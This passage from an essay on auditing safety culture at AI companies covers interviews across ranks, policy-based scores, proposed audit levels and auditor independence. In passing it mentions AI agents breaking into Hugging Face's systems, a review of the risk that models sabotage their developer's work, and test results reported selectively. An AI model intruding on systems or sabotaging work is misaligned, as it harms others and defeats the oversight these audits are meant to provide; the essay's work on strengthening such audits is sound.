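Official backing helped to get a response. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The panel had given Boeing six months to produce an action plan, but the head of the FAA cut this to 90 days (Office of Senator Cantwell, 2024), a deadline no academic could have set. Changing the culture takes longer. In a Boeing staff survey from May 2024, obtained by the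 Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024), only 47% answered favorably when asked whether their team kept up its standards when the schedule was tight. That is worrying at a company that builds airplanes, although some of the rest may have been neutral.

### Why auditors should interview every rank

The gaps at BP and Boeing fit the National Academies' observation that people higher in an organization think better of its safety culture because bad news rarely reaches them. This can happen without anyone lying. For example, if an engineer's concern must pass through a team lead, a director and a vice president to reach the chief executive, and each of the three passes on 60% of the concerns they hear, the chief executive hears about 22% of engineers' concerns. The chief executive can then honestly tell an auditor that staff have few concerns.

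The choice of interviewees can decide the result. In a hypothetical company with 20 executives, 180 managers and 800 other employees, suppose that 90% of the executives, 70% of the managers and 40% of the other employees would say that a bad test result could delay a launch. That is 46% of the whole company. An auditor who interviewed ten people at each level would hear yes from 67% of them, and one who interviewed only executives would hear it from 90%. Auditors should report the three levels separately, because a board would learn more from the differences between them than from any average.

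When executives and lower-ranking staff give different accounts, the executives may be right. They may know about a launch they postponed for reasons they never explained to the engineers. An auditor with access to the records can check for such a postponement, whereas an academic would usually have to leave the disagreement unresolved.

Workers may also withhold information from interviewers. The National Academies mention fear of losing a job, causing conflict or creating more work for colleagues, and a belief that nothing will change. Staff sometimes trust an outsider more than their own managers, which is an argument for outside auditors. They are less likely to cooperate with a second audit if the company never tells them what the first one found.

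### Scores based on published policies

Most public assessments of safety culture at AI companies don't involve interviews. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave NVIDIA 75% for risk culture based on a few passages in the company's published policy. These described the interviews with engineers mentioned earlier, regular safety drills, and "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of staff. The next highest scores were 50%, for xAI and Anthropic. xAI earned its score partly by suggesting that it might survey employees about future developments in AI, and Anthropic partly by requiring regular training in information security.

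Even if NVIDIA does everything its policy describes, a survey about the future of AI and a course on information security are little evidence of whether anyone can delay a launch. The study's researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, acknowledge that a company with good habits and a short policy could score below a careless one that writes well, and that outsiders can't tell the two apart without independent audits. They also found that xAI had released its Grok 4 model without the usual published account of its tests, although it had committed to sharing its results.

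Scores like these can also change when a company rewords its policy without changing its practices. xAI lost points in several categories after it revised its policy, replacing "would" with "may" in a number of places, though an engineer at the company might not have noticed any difference. The new wording matters to a regulator who wants to hold xAI to its commitments, and scoring documents is an easy way to catch such changes.

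### Staff interviews in audits of AI companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors examine whole companies, including their culture, and not just individual models. They note that few existing assessments cover culture. Their four levels of audit differ in how much the auditor must take on trust.

| Level | Length | Whom the auditor interviews | Examples of records | Rough cost |
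|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Key staff, about governance and reporting lines | Documents on one system | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Staff in safety, security, policy and product teams | Release checklists, records of decisions, samples of test logs | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Anyone relevant | Internal messages about safety and security | Several million dollars a year |
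| 4 | Continuous | Staff at short notice | Logs that reveal tampering | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. The key staff interviewed at level 1 are likely to be fairly senior, so their answers will probably be too rosy. At level 2, auditors would ask people in several departments how decisions are really made, and might hear about a habit of cutting corners. Brundage and colleagues include a full assessment of safety culture only at level 3, which they consider at least very difficult today. In the near term, then, auditors would pick up clues about culture while mainly investigating other things.

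Those clues could still be valuable. In the earlier example, a team reran a test after a bad result and recorded only the better one. A level 2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests, and Brundage and colleagues expect this to expose companies that report only favorable results. If the auditor sampled this launch, she could ask about the missing run without relying on the engineer to bring it up. But if she sampled 5 of the company's 40 launches at random, the chance of including it would be only one in eight. A dated record kept by an observer on the team, like the audit trail Wu proposed, would help her decide where to look.

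A company can also employ its own auditors, who report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they check. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, class interviews as "operational" evidence, along with incident records and demonstrations of how a process works. They argue that without such evidence, an auditor can confirm that a control exists and makes sense on paper, but not that anyone uses it. They also warn against relying on interviews and governance documents alone. The credit agency Equifax had written policies and lists of risks before it lost customers' data in 2017, yet it failed to fix a flaw it knew about.

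Internal auditors know the company and can handle its secrets safely, but outsiders may suspect them of going easy on their employer. Gomez and colleagues favor a permanent internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. They cite a review in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. Anthropic answered questions in writing and in interviews and completed a checklist, and METR judged where the evidence was strong or limited. This is better than accepting the report as written, but much of the evidence was still what Anthropic said about itself.

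### Guarded answers, paying clients and unpublished results

A company that knows an auditor is coming can prepare its staff. Some preparation is legitimate, since employees need to know what they may disclose. But an engineer who has just been briefed by the legal department will probably give short answers and say only what she can prove. Lawsuits and investigations make employees more guarded, because a frank audit report could become evidence against the company. Coaching also adds to ordinary social desirability bias. The auditor's best defense is to ask for cases she can look up, such as a launch that an employee stopped, because it is harder to invent such a case than to coach staff to say that anyone can stop a launch.

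Payment is another problem. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor's fee should never depend on the findings, but that this isn't enough, because the auditor may hope for another contract next year. At level 3, they would require someone other than the company to pay. Several of the co-authors work for organizations that assess AI systems and could gain from a bigger market, although their proposed independence rules would restrict those organizations too.

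BP's panel shows that a review can be harsh even when the company under review pays for it. *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* thanked BP for funding the panel and called its work independent and credible. But the panel was formed for a single review, so its members had no yearly contract to renew. They also had public reputations to protect, and the Chemical Safety Board was waiting for the result. BP could comment on factual accuracy, but only the panel controlled the final text. A small firm that audits one of a handful of AI companies every year would find it much harder to be so blunt.

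Other organizations could also learn from BP's mistakes because the report was public. The Department of Energy (2007) summarized it in an advisory for its own facilities. AI companies have promised much less openness. None of the 12 policies that SaferAI scored commits the company to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Brundage and colleagues propose giving boards the full audit and allowing outsiders a summary or a redacted version.

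Outside inquiries can be narrow even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that the investigation was limited to seven questions agreed in advance and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved. They had so little room to pursue anything unexpected that they would have had trouble investigating the company's culture even if they had wanted to.

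An auditor could protect trade secrets and still publish something useful about her interviews. She could state how many people she interviewed at each rank, who chose them, and whether a manager or company lawyer sat in. She could also report, for example, that 11 of 14 engineers but only 1 of 5 executives knew that a team had rerun a test before a launch after getting a bad result. Readers wouldn't learn which model it was or who had talked, but the board would know that it needed to find out at what level people had stopped passing the result up.
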